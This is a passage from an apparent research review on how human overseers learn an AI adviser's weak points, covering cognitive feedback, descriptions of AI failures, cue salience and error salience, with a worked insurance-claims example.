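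Cognitive information doesn't help on its own, because an overseer who learns that she treats handwritten and typed claims alike still doesn't know whether that is a mistake. It is more surprising that cognitive information adds nothing to task information, since with both she could compare what she does with what she should do. Perhaps people already know roughly how they judge, or perhaps they just adopt the new weights and don't need a description of the old ones. Neither experiment tested functional validity information alone, so the results show only that it adds little once people have the other two parts.

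### When the cues are categories

In the baseball task, the outcome was a number. Extra feedback has often failed in tasks where the cues and the outcome are categories, such as square or triangle. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), 972 students each predicted 300 times whether a left or a right arrow would appear. The cues were the shape of a figure (square or triangle) and the direction of the bars it was built from (vertical or horizontal). One cue had a validity of about 0.6. The other had a validity of about 0 in one task and 0.4 in the other. If both values of each cue were equally common, someone who always followed the stronger cue would have been right about 80% of the time in either task.

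Every student saw the correct arrow after each prediction. Most of the 32 groups also saw a five-second message every 10 or 20 trials. Depending on the group, the message showed the validity of each cue, how much the student had used each cue, both, or the percentage of correct predictions. It covered recent trials, all trials so far, or both.

None of the messages helped. Castellan reports in the abstract that all types except percentage correct made performance worse, but the detailed results are less clear. The proportion of correct predictions did not differ systematically between the types of message. Students whose messages covered only recent trials or only the whole session were right less often than students who received both or neither. Castellan also measured how close students came to always choosing the more likely arrow. On this measure, the groups that saw their percentage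 correct did worse than the other message groups in one task and better in the other.

The messages about validity also left out which outcome each cue value predicted. Castellan told the students that a weight of 0 meant a cue was useless and that a weight of 1 meant it would allow a correct prediction every time. Students given a weight of 0.6 for the bars therefore knew to pay attention to them, but not whether vertical bars meant left or right. With quantities, people can fall back on assuming that more of one means more of the other, but there is no similarly obvious assumption for bars and arrows.

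Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, ran three experiments to find out why extra feedback tends to help with quantities but not with categories. They found that it can also help with categories if it lets people infer each cue's polarity, meaning which value of the cue goes with which outcome. This offers an explanation of Castellan's result, but probably not a complete one. His students could also learn the polarity from the arrows, and with only two cues, those who did may have had little left to learn from a weight.

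Polarity matters in the insurance office as well. If the overseer knows which way both cues point and weights them equally, her achievement is 0.36, close to the maximum of 0.40. If she weights them equally but thinks the adviser does better on handwritten claims, her achievement is −0.17, worse than guessing. Telling her that the advice is worse on handwritten claims would prevent this mistake, but telling her that handwriting has a validity of 0.37 would not.

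Knowing the polarity of each cue can also mislead people. Weston and colleagues' participants seem to have used it to add up the cues, although the relation in the task was not linear. The errors of the adviser described earlier depended on label and handwriting together, so neither cue has a polarity on its own, and a useful description would have to name the combinations.

### Telling people where an adviser fails

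In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), Seong and Bisantz had participants identify aircraft using an automated aid whose quality varied. Some also received cognitive feedback, which was information about the aid based on the lens model. These participants performed significantly better, and their trust corresponded more closely to the aid's quality. They could also compensate for a poor aid. This supports the proposal in *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* to give users such information in advance.

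With modern AI systems, a list of cue weights may be hard to obtain or to understand. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, instead described how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of case. For a spam filter, such a description might be that it wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They tested the idea with 225 people on three tasks, which were spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The procedure was the same for each task:

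1. Participants read an introduction and saw some example cases with the correct labels.
2. Those who would work with the AI learned that it was 90% accurate overall.
3. Everyone labelled 30 cases. Twenty came from the whole data set, and five came from each of two kinds of case on which the AI did much worse.
4. On those ten cases, one group saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy on cases of that kind. A second group saw only the AI's answer, and a third worked without AI.

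The descriptions could raise accuracy in two ways. On the ten cases with a description, people could correct the AI's errors. On the other 20, where the AI was more accurate, they tended to rely on it more than people who saw no descriptions. Their ratings of how trustworthy and helpful the AI was did not change significantly.

The benefit varied between tasks. Cabrera and colleagues explain that it depends on how obvious the AI's failures already are and whether people can correct them. People don't need a warning when they can see that the AI has mislabelled a picture. Learning that the AI often misnames a bird also won't help someone find the right name if they can't tell that bird from a similar one.

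The participants also didn't have to remember the descriptions or recognise where they applied, because the screen showed each one with the relevant cases. The experiment therefore tests whether people use such information, and is weaker evidence about whether they could learn it in training and apply it later. An insurer could show its overseer a similar description with every handwritten claim, if its software can detect handwriting.

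An insurer that knows about the handwriting problem may not be able to fix the adviser right away, but a description of the problem can help in the meantime. Cabrera and colleagues note that developers often can't repair one failure in a modern AI system without causing others, and that the training data they need may be expensive or hard to get.

### Accuracy on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) showed people a figure for the AI's accuracy with each case. Their 272 participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The experimenters produced the figures by training a decision tree, a simpler model that sorts cases into groups by checking their features one at a time, to predict when the AI would be wrong. The screen showed the AI's answer, its overall accuracy of 80%, and its accuracy for people in the same group.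 For one person, this last figure was 82.5%.

Other groups saw the AI's answer alone, the answer after being told the AI was 80% accurate, or the answer along with the AI's confidence in it. Another group had no AI. Participants did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The experimenters chose four of these so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both below 80%, which gave participants a useful warning. On the other four, both figures were above 80%, which was misleading. The table shows how each display changed the odds that a participant's answer would match the AI's, compared with people who saw only the AI's answer. For example, if someone's answers match the AI's 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.5 gives 2 to 1, or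 67%.

| The AI's advice | Told it is 80% accurate | Shown its confidence | Shown accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | × 1.32 | × 2.06 | × 2.23 |
| Wrong, with a useful warning | × 1.38 | × 0.61 | × 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a misleading figure | × 1.31 | × 2.79 | × 1.88 |

(People in the first column saw neither figure, and their two results for wrong advice could be due to chance.)

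People who saw accuracy on similar cases followed more correct advice and rejected more of the AI's errors that came with a warning. But they accepted more of the errors that came with a misleading figure, and there was no clear difference across all eight errors. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy on similar cases led to slightly better calibrated trust than showing confidence did, but the differences between those two groups were not statistically significant.

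The gains in accuracy were small. Participants were right on 78% of cases without AI, 79% when they saw only its answer, 82.5% when they also saw its confidence and 81.5% when they instead also saw its accuracy on similar people. The last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, although the experimenters had recruited that group separately. Always following the AI would have been right on 80% of cases. The 2.5-point difference between participants who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people and those who saw only its answer is small enough to be due to chance. All groups received outcome feedback, so the experiment shows only what these displays add to that feedback and can't show how they compare with it.

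### Teaching with chosen examples

An overseer can also learn where an adviser fails from a few well-chosen cases before she starts work. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had crowd workers answer questions about passages of text, with help from an AI. In the teaching phase, each example had four steps:

1. The worker read the question and passage, saw the AI's output, and either answered or let the AI answer.
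2. The worker learned how they and the AI had done.
3. The screen showed what the example had in common with similar cases.
4. The worker wrote down a lesson, stating what characterised these cases and whether to trust the AI on them.

An algorithm chose the examples, using a model of how people generalise. For each teaching example *i*, let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the AI can be expected to do at least as well as the person, and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that on a new case, the person recalls the examples that are similar enough and follows the AI if

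Σ *K*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *K*ᵢ > ½

where *K*ᵢ is the similarity between the new case and example *i*. Suppose a new insurance claim has a similarity of 0.9 to an example on which the overseer should have rejected the advice, and 0.6 to one on which she should have followed it. The result is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, so she rejects the advice. If no example is similar enough, the model assumes that she falls back on her earlier habits.

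The algorithm starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one that would most reduce the errors the person and AI make together. It also chooses how widely each lesson should apply, because a lesson that covers too few cases is of little use and one that covers too many may mix cases that call for different decisions.

About half of the workers who went through the teaching correctly identified where the AI tended to fail, and their performance improved. The other half saw well-chosen examples, with feedback on each, and still drew the wrong lesson. The teaching may not explain all of the difference between the two halves, because the workers who found the pattern may have been more able or attentive to begin with. The algorithm also needs a measure of similarity, which may come from a neural network, and people who judge similarity differently from that measure will apply the lessons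 to different cases.

Cabrera and colleagues' participants did not have to find any pattern themselves, so a written description is safer than examples if someone can write one. Examples may still help with failures that are hard to put into words.

### Warnings and explanations

A warning that an adviser makes mistakes is the least specific description of its failures. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants looked at images of tissue and judged from the proportion of dark and light cells whether a patient had an invented disease. In the first two experiments, everyone classified 60 images with help from a systematically biased AI and then 25 without it. The unaided images showed whether people had picked up the AI's bias and would repeat its mistakes on their own.

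In the first experiment, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising the errors reduced how often people followed wrong advice and later repeated the bias more than emphasising the accuracy did. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song that found no difference between these two wordings, so the advantage of emphasising errors is uncertain. In the second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases in AI also reduced the transfer of bias.

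The third experiment added a group that received the warning but no AI support. The warning again partly protected people who used the AI, but they still made more errors than the group without AI. For people who can do the task well alone, removing the biased adviser may therefore work better than giving a warning.

These effects are larger than we might expect from a message that is the same for every case. The medical students mentioned earlier followed ChatGPT's diagnoses just as much with a general warning as without one. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. In an earlier study with a similar classification task, Vicente and Matute found that people did well without help and that the AI's errors were noticeable. A reminder to look carefully may be enough in such a task, but an insurance overseer couldn't learn from it that the errors are on handwritten claims.

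A warning may also lose its effect over time. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people combine the accuracy they are told with the accuracy they see:

expected accuracy = (κ × stated accuracy + number right) / (κ + number seen)

κ is the number of observed cases that the statement counts as. If κ is 10, someone who hears that an AI is right 80% of the time and then sees it get 20 cases right in a row will expect it to be right 93% of the time. The formula is part of a theory that has not yet been tested as a whole. Trattner also cites research in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about them.

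The same formula shows how a specific description could steady an overseer's judgment. Suppose she hears that the adviser is right on 55% of handwritten claims, and κ is again 10. Three correct recommendations in a row raise her expectation to 65%, still below her own accuracy of 75%. In the earlier example of the prediction-error rule, they raised it to 77%. But she will also be slow to notice if the description goes out of date. If an update raises the adviser's accuracy on these claims to 85%, she will need to see about 20 typical outcomes before her expectation reaches 75%.

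Explanations of an AI's answers describe what led to an answer, not how often such answers are right. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants first predicted on their own whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then predicted again with an AI's prediction. Some saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned what had happened after each final prediction.

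Outcome feedback increased how far people moved towards the AI's predictions by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller and less reliable effects, and combining the two added no benefit. But neither improved accuracy much, even though the AI was more accurate on average than the participants. The increase in reliance therefore doesn't show that people learned when to rely on the AI. The result also isn't evidence against describing the AI's failures, because the charts did not show where it tended to be wrong.

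### Failures that the author doesn't know about

The main objection to describing an adviser's failures is that a description can include only the failures its writer knows about. This is a serious problem because of how people respond to what they are told. Cabrera and colleagues' participants relied more on the AI when a case had no description, and Behzad and colleagues' participants accepted more errors when the figure on the screen was misleadingly high. If the insurer describes the handwriting problem but misses another, its overseer may catch fewer of the other errors than she would have without any description.

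Whoever writes the feedback doesn't have to find the AI's failures alone. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that represents past cases as points in a mathematical space, with similar cases close together, and looks for groups of neighbouring cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, contrasting it with other cases and revising the description over several rounds. People learn the resulting rules before they start work. In studies on recognising objects in images and answering questions, this could make people and AI more accurate together. Cabrera and colleagues also mention systems that ask large numbers of people to look for unknown failures.

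These methods can find failures that no developer had thought of, but they will not find them all. Behzad and colleagues' decision tree, for instance, classified the AI's answers as right or wrong with only 66% accuracy. A search through past cases also requires the correct answers, so it can't find the adviser's failures on a kind of claim the insurer has never investigated.

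## How noticeable a cue is

Cue salience is how readily people notice a cue, whatever its validity. On the insurance office's screen, the confidence label is much larger and more salient than the handwriting tag, but the tag is more valid (0.37 against 0.13). An overseer who has no description of the adviser's failures must find the tag herself.

Salience also differs from familiarity and from the belief that a cue matters. An overseer who has used other software with confidence scores may find the label familiar and so easy to read, and the words "high confidence" suggest that the advice is good. She might still look for the label if the insurer printed it in tiny grey type. A flashing logo would catch her eye even if she thought it meaningless. In *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, Platzer and Bröder (2012) give the example of a suspect's nervousness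 in a police interview, which is easy to see but almost useless for detecting lies.

### Measuring salience without measuring learning

Experimenters need to measure a cue's salience separately from how quickly people learn about it. Otherwise, they can't use its salience to explain why people learn about it quickly.

In *A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes*, Bröder, Undorf and Gututui (2025) asked 51 people to rate how similar pairs of cartoon figures looked. Each figure combined one of five animals with a hat, clothing, shoes and a piece of equipment. A regression on 12,261 ratings showed how much each feature contributed to perceived similarity. The animal mattered most, followed by the clothing. Hats and equipment mattered less, and shoes hardly mattered at all. The raters had nothing to predict, so the result couldn't reflect what they had learned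 about the features' validity.

Response times are another measure of how noticeable a cue is. In *Being in the Know* (Arunkumar, Rothermund and colleagues, 2022), participants saw a circle of letters, one red and the rest blue, and then classified a digit as odd or even. On a few trials, the digit appeared where the red letter or a particular blue letter had been. People responded 17 milliseconds faster when the digit was in the red letter's place than when it was in the blue letter's. In a second experiment the difference was 12 milliseconds, which could be due to chance (p = .06).

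Other experiments have weaker evidence of salience. Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, used coloured squares and Chinese characters as cues. They expected the colours to be more salient, and saw support for this when participants learned them more easily. But the participants couldn't read Chinese, so the colours were also more familiar and probably easier to remember.

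### A learning rate for each cue

The prediction-error rule can represent salience by giving each cue its own learning rate. After each case, the weight of every cue that was present changes by

α*ᵢ* × (*R* − Σ*V*)

where α*ᵢ* is the learning rate of cue *i*, *R* is the outcome and Σ*V* is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. A salient cue's weight therefore moves further in response to the same error. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a computer implementation of several models of conditioning, explain that in the Rescorla-Wagner model these rates are fixed and depend on how intense the cue and the outcome are.

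What salience does to the final weights depends on whether the cues ever appear apart.

### Two cues that always appear together

Suppose two cues always appear together and an outcome of 1 always follows. The more noticeable cue has a learning rate of 0.4 and the other 0.1, and both weights start at zero.

| Case | Prediction error | Weight of salient cue | Weight of other cue |
|---|---|---|---|
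| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| After many cases | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The salient cue gains four times as much weight as the other in every case, so its weight is always four times as large. Learning stops when the weights add up to 1, because no error remains. In general, each cue's share of the total is its learning rate divided by the sum of the rates. The two cues are equally valid, and either would have reached a weight of 1 on its own. Psychologists call this loss of weight to another cue overshadowing.

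Alcalá and colleagues tested for overshadowing by also training some cues alone. In the first experiment, 99 people learned which signs on an imaginary machine warned of an electric shock. A sign could be a coloured square, a Chinese character, or a character on a coloured square, and each sign appeared eight times. Participants then rated each colour and character from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to lead to a shock. Among the cues that had signalled a shock, those that had shared a sign scored lower than those trained alone, by 14.5 points for colours and 16.3 points for characters.

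So people do show overshadowing, but the details don't fit the simple rule well. Under the rule, the two cues' losses should add up to the full weight of one cue once learning is complete. The losses look too small for that, though eight presentations may not have been enough to complete the learning. The more salient cue should also lose less. That happened among people who saw each sign for one second, where the characters showed a reliable loss and the colours didn't. With three seconds, only the colours showed a reliable loss, and with nine seconds both did. In some animal experiments, pairing a cue with a more salient one even improved learning about the less salient cue, which can't happen under the rule if learning starts from zero.

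Viewing time affected which part of a sign people learned about. After seeing a sign for one second, they rated its colour as a better warning than the character shown with it, but after nine seconds they rated the two nearly equally. An overseer in a hurry may likewise learn more about a large label than about a small tag.

Arunkumar and colleagues found a more extreme division between a noticeable cue and a less noticeable one. In each circle of eight letters, the red letter and one of the blue letters each predicted with 90% accuracy whether the next digit would be odd or even. The participants (70 in the first experiment and 67 in the second) only had to classify the digit, and nobody told them that the letters mattered. The experimenters later tested the two letters separately. People's error rate was about five percentage points higher when the digit contradicted the red letter's prediction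 than when it matched. The blue letter produced no such increase in either experiment.

Only participants who could consistently guess what the red letter predicted showed a reliable effect, which fits the idea that people learn by testing hypotheses. These participants seem to have noticed a rule about the red letters and never considered one about the blue letters. But no group saw the blue letter without a red one beside it, so it is unclear whether the red letter prevented people from learning about the blue one or whether they would have overlooked it among six other blue letters anyway.

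### Cues that come apart

The second result concerns cues that sometimes appear without each other. On average, a cue's weight stops changing when

α*ᵢ* × (average prediction error over the cases with cue *i*) = 0

If α*ᵢ* is above zero, the average error must be zero, so the value of α*ᵢ* doesn't affect the answer. Each cue gives one such equation, and together these are the equations that a linear regression solves to find the best weights. They have a single solution unless one cue is an exact weighted sum of the others, as happens when two cues always appear together. In that case, any two weights that add up to 1 leave no error, so the learning rates and starting weights determine which pair the learner reaches.

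In the insurance office, the label and the tag vary independently, so the rule ends near the same weights however noticeable each cue is. High confidence adds about ten points, and handwriting subtracts about 35. The weights still shift a little with each new outcome, and those of the more noticeable cues shift most.

*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) discusses a formula from Rescorla and Wagner for a single cue. If the outcome follows the cue with probability π, the cue's weight settles at

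πβ₁ / (πβ₁ + (1 − π)β₂)

Here β₁ is the learning rate when the outcome occurs and β₂ the rate when it doesn't. The cue's salience does not appear in the formula. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the weight is π. If they differ, the weight stays biased even after long experience. An overseer who learned twice as much from correct advice as from errors would come to expect the adviser to be right on 71% of handwritten claims, when the true figure is 55%. *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations* (Ghirlanda, 2018) gives a method for calculating the final weights in many such models without simulating the learning.

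Salience doesn't change the final weights here, but it can greatly affect how long people take to reach them. Suppose the overseer's expectations for typed claims are already right and only the weight of the tag has to change. With a learning rate of 0.1, she gets halfway to the correct weight after about seven handwritten claims, or 35 claims in all. With a rate of 0.02, she needs about 35 handwritten claims, or 175 in all.

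Learning is slower still if one cue rarely appears without the other. Suppose the two cues in the table have settled at 0.8 and 0.2, but only the less noticeable one predicts the outcome. The more noticeable cue then appears alone and the outcome doesn't follow, so its weight drops from 0.8 to 0.48. Over the next cases with both cues, it regains four times as much weight as the other cue gains, and the two settle at about 0.74 and 0.26. Each exception like this lowers the more noticeable cue's settled weight by 8%, so it takes eight or nine to halve it. With one exception every 50 cases, that takes over 400 cases.

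### When the important cue is hard to notice

Bröder and colleagues tested the effect of salience with the cartoon figures. Ninety-nine people estimated the "social status" of figures on a scale from 0 to 100 and saw the correct number after each of 120 trials. Four features could add at most 46, 31, 15 and 8 points respectively, and the fifth had no effect. For one group, the most salient feature (the animal) was the most important and the shoes had no effect. These roles were swapped for the other group. The experimenters told both groups in advance which animals, hats and so on tended to go with higher status, so participants mainly had to learn how much each feature mattered.

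On 30 further trials without feedback, the first group's typical error was 26 points and the second group's was 35. Someone who always answered 50 would have been off by about 40 points, so the second group had learned very little. In the last 30 trials with feedback, the judgments of 28 of its 54 members correlated less than 0.20 with the correct answers, compared with 7 of 45 in the first group. When the experimenters excluded these people, as planned, the first group was still more accurate, but the groups did not clearly differ in how fast they improved (p = .38). With everyone included, the first group improved faster (p = .003). The full sample is the better guide because the exclusions removed mostly people who had trouble with the inconspicuous cues.

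Since the features varied separately, the simple rule implies that both groups would eventually reach the same weights. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because it ended when even the first group's weights were far from the best ones. Prior beliefs may also explain part of the difference between the groups, since people may find it more plausible that a creature's status depends on what kind of animal it is than on its shoes.

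Hammer, Sloutsky and Grill-Spector (2015), in *Feature saliency and feedback information interactively impact visual category learning*, followed learning long enough to see some people catch up. Sixty adults had to work out which of three features, such as body width or horn thickness, separated two subspecies of invented creature. They saw two creatures at a time and had 2.2 seconds to decide whether both belonged to the same subspecies. All three features varied obviously in some tasks and subtly in others. When the feedback was clear, a single pair and its answer were enough to identify the relevant feature, but when it was ambiguous, two features remained possible and participants had to combine information from several trials.

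When the features were obvious, people learned equally well from clear and ambiguous feedback. When the features were subtle and the feedback was clear, people learned more slowly but eventually did as well as those who saw obvious features, as the simple rule would suggest. When the features were subtle and the feedback was ambiguous, people learned something but remained less accurate than the others.

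The statistical evidence for this combined effect is borderline. The contrast testing whether salience and feedback together changed the course of learning had p = .055. Over the whole session, the effect of salience was clear (p < .002) and that of feedback was uncertain (p = .059). When Hammer and colleagues compared accuracy before and after learning on the test trials alone, the combined effect was significant (p < .05). They also treated 96 sets of results from 60 people as if each came from a different person, which makes these p-values harder to trust.

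Hammer and colleagues attribute the result to a circular problem. People have to concentrate on a subtle feature to get better at seeing it, but they don't know which feature to concentrate on until they can see the differences. Before any feedback, participants mistook creatures of different subspecies for members of the same subspecies 61% of the time when the features were subtle, compared with 36% when they were obvious.

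An insurance overseer often gets ambiguous feedback. When the AI's low-confidence advice on a handwritten claim turns out to be wrong, she could blame the handwriting, the low confidence, some other feature of the claim, or chance.

### Attention that changes with experience

The second result requires learning rates to stay above zero. If the overseer stops looking at the tag, the tag's learning rate is zero and its weight doesn't change, however many outcomes she sees. Several theories therefore allow attention to change during learning. Fixman and colleagues compare two that differ on which cues attract attention.

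In Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, people pay more attention to the cues that have predicted best so far. This helps once they have found a good cue, but if the AI happens to get the first few handwritten claims right, the overseer may stop attending to the handwriting tag and then learn little from later errors. In the version that Fixman and colleagues implement, a cue's learning rate can't fall below 0.05, so an overseer modeled this way would keep learning slowly, while a real person might ignore the tag completely.

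In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's theory, people pay more attention to a cue when the outcomes that follow it are surprising. In a later version, the learning rate after each case is a weighted average of the old rate and the size of the latest error. Suppose the overseer expects the advice to be right 83% of the time on every claim. Her average error is 0.47 on handwritten claims and 0.24 on typed ones, so the tag on handwritten claims should become more noticeable just because the adviser is unreliable when it appears.

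Evidence supports both theories, and some models combine them. In one by Mike Le Pelley, Mackintosh's kind of attention determines which cues people learn about, and Pearce and Hall's kind affects how fast they learn. Giving the original rule more trials may not make it match what people learn. In *Cue competition in human categorization*, Melz, Cheng and colleagues report that the rule's final weights differ systematically from what people learn about categories.

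Earlier training can also reduce overshadowing. In a second experiment, Alcalá and colleagues first gave people tasks in which colours, characters or both were relevant. Cues from a category that had been relevant in those tasks were overshadowed less later, even though the specific colours and characters were new. If this carries over to AI advisers, an overseer who has worked with another system that misread handwriting might notice the tag sooner, even if it's just as small.

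### Graphs and numbers

How a screen shows a cue can also affect learning. *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017) reports an experiment in which people learned from several uncertain cues, with the cues and feedback shown as graphics or numbers. Participants learned better with graphics, with fewer cues and with greater working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Greater capacity helped more with graphics than with numbers.

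Balzer and colleagues had found little difference between giving students cognitive feedback as graphs and as text. The two results are compatible, because a student can study a summary of the task at leisure, while a person who learns from single cases has to take in new cues and a new outcome every time. The 2017 experiment changed the format of both the cues and the feedback, so either change may have produced the benefit. Graphics may also make values easier to compare without making them more noticeable.

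### What the overseer sees in 100 claims

In a typical 100 claims, the insurance adviser makes 17 errors.

| Kind of claim | Advice wrong | Advice right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 11 | 39 | 22% |
| High confidence | 6 | 44 | 12% |
| Handwritten | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| Typed | 8 | 72 | 10% |

If the overseer thinks only about the errors, the confidence label looks like the better cue, because the errors split 11 to 6 by confidence but almost evenly between handwritten and typed claims. To see how much the handwriting tag matters, she also has to consider that only 20 of the 100 claims were handwritten. The label therefore usually has the advantage both because it is easier to see and because it seems to account for more of the errors.

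A learner who follows the prediction-error rule has a similar problem. *Two base rates, two weights* points out that such a learner at first tracks how often a cue and an outcome occur together, and comes to track the cue's validity only with more training.

Some of the errors support the wrong explanation. On average, five of the nine errors on handwritten claims also carry a low-confidence label. An overseer who has noticed only the label will count all five as evidence that the label explains the errors. Only four of the 17 errors are on handwritten claims with a high-confidence label. The label can't explain those four, but she might attribute them to chance.

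The claims on which the advice was correct provide better evidence. Treating low confidence as a warning would give her 39 false alarms, while treating the handwriting tag as one would give her 11. But when the advice is correct, she has little reason to go back and look for a small tag.

### What highlighting a cue gains and costs

The insurer can make the tag more noticeable by enlarging it or putting it next to the recommendation. If this raised the tag's learning rate from 0.02 to 0.1, the overseer would get halfway to the correct weight after 35 claims instead of 175. She would still have to learn from outcomes what the tag means, unless the insurer told her.

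Highlighting the weaker cue can make her decisions worse. The table shows how accurate she would be under different rules for when to reject the advice and decide a claim herself.

| When she rejects the advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 83% |
| Low confidence | 81.5% |
| Handwritten | 87% |
| Handwritten or low confidence | 83% |
| Handwritten and low confidence | 85.5% |

Suppose the large label leads her to reject all low-confidence advice. If she then discovers the handwriting problem but keeps rejecting low-confidence advice too, her accuracy rises only from 81.5% to 83%, which is no better than following all the advice. She reaches 87% only when she stops acting on the label.

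People may find that difficult even if they know which cue is better. Platzer and Bröder had 67 students memorise the clothes of ten suspects in an invented murder case. The students then learned how many witnesses agreed about each item of clothing the murderer had worn, which determined the item's validity, or how much it should count. They chose the more likely murderer from pairs of suspects, seeing only names and portraits and recalling the clothes from memory. Two groups of 17 had learned the clothes from pictures. In the group whose most noticeable item was also the most valid, 12 students used take-the-best, deciding by a single item. In the group whose most noticeable item was the least valid, only five did, and nine combined several items.

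Those five were also slower than the students who combined items, while in the other conditions take-the-best users were faster. Platzer and Bröder conclude that ignoring a salient cue takes effort. Nobody in the group with misleading pictures relied only on the most salient item, so the students had not forgotten what the witnesses said. Some may have doubted that so many witnesses would agree about an inconspicuous bag, but Platzer and Bröder report the same effect in a later experiment about forged paintings, where that doubt would make little sense.

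A cue's salience can therefore affect both how a person learns the cue's validity and how she makes decisions after learning it. *Attention as an acquisition and performance variable (AAPV)* (Craddock and Miller, 2014) presents a model of conditioning in which a cue's salience changes during learning and also influences the response at test.

It is harder to say how much a highlighted weak cue interferes with learning about a better one. The experiment with cartoon figures made the worthless cue conspicuous and the best cue inconspicuous, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A cleaner test would keep the tag the same and vary only the size of the confidence label.

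In this office, an overseer who knows about the handwriting problem would lose nothing if the insurer removed the label, because her best policy doesn't depend on it. But an insurer that doesn't know about the problem is more likely to highlight the label, because confidence is an obvious thing for an adviser to report and the insurer has no reason to think the tag deserves more space.

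## What people infer from the errors they notice

An overseer learns an adviser's weak points from its errors, but only those she knows about. Error salience is how obvious it is to her that a given piece of advice is wrong. It affects which errors she learns from and how much each one counts, whereas cue salience affects which features of a claim she learns about. Even a very prominent handwriting tag wouldn't help an overseer who never realised that the advice on tagged claims was often wrong.

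Suppose the insurance overseer is never told the outcomes and learns of an error only if she spots it herself. On typed claims, the adviser's wrong figures visibly differ from the printed ones, and she spots 80% of the errors. On handwritten claims, a misread figure looks plausible unless she stops to decipher the form, and she spots 20%.

| In 100 claims | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 80 | 20 |
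| Errors the adviser makes | 8 | 9 |
| Errors she spots | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy as it appears to her | 92% | 91% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 55% |

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how much exposure people had to a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were. It evaluated the sensitivity of their reliability estimates (roughly, whether the estimates differ when the reliability does) and their calibration (whether they match the true figure). The overseer in the table does badly on both. Her estimates are too high, and they are one point apart when the true figures are 35 points apart. More exposure wouldn't help her, because she would see errors in the same misleading proportions in the next thousand claims.

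The errors she does notice may also change her expectation more than correct recommendations do, because a glaring error attracts more attention. In the prediction-error rule, errors would then have a higher learning rate. If that rate were four times as high for errors on typed claims, she would come to expect the adviser to be right about 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 4) = 69% of the time on those claims. That is below her own accuracy of 75%, so she would reject advice that is right 90% of the time.

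How much people hold an error against an adviser may depend on the error's consequences and apparent cause. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), people used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, which should close at six inches. A forecast two inches too low does no harm if it predicted three inches and five fell, but it leads to the wrong decision if it predicted four and six fell.

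In Short's first experiment, with 208 people, the forecasts were wrong because weather is hard to predict. In the second, with 163 people, they were wrong because the algorithm had miscalculated, which people who also saw the raw data could detect. Short suggests that people may forgive the first kind of error more readily. Trust was high overall and rose with the reliability of the forecasts. But because the two kinds of error appeared in separate experiments, it is hard to say how much the cause of an error mattered.

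### False alarms and misses

A warning system can miss a real danger or give a false alarm. False alarms are often easier to notice, because an alarm interrupts people and prompts them to check, while a miss may leave no sign until something goes wrong. Earlier research had found that the two errors affect behaviour differently, but it was unclear whether this was because one is more noticeable.

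In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made misses and false alarms equally salient. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid prone to one error or the other. Both kinds of aid lowered trust by similar amounts. Compliance (acting on the aid's warnings) was higher with the aid that tended to miss dangers, while reliance (in the narrow sense of not intervening while the aid is silent) was higher with the aid that tended to give false alarms.

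An invented example shows why this behaviour makes sense. Two aids each monitor 200 encounters, half of them dangerous, and each makes 40 errors.

| | Aid prone to misses | Aid prone to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 30 |
| Right overall | 80% | 80% |
| Right when it warns | 88% | 75% |
| Right when it is silent | 75% | 88% |

The aids are equally accurate overall, so neither deserves more trust in general. But a warning from the first deserves more attention, and silence from the second is safer to rely on. Jackson and colleagues' participants seem to have learned this difference in conditional reliability. They can't have learned this merely by noticing one kind of error more than the other.

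### Failures on easy tasks

In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson reported that an automated aid's errors damage trust most on tasks people find easy. One possible reason is that people know the right answer on these tasks, so they are more likely to notice the error. They may also think that an aid that fails at an easy task can't be much good at harder ones.

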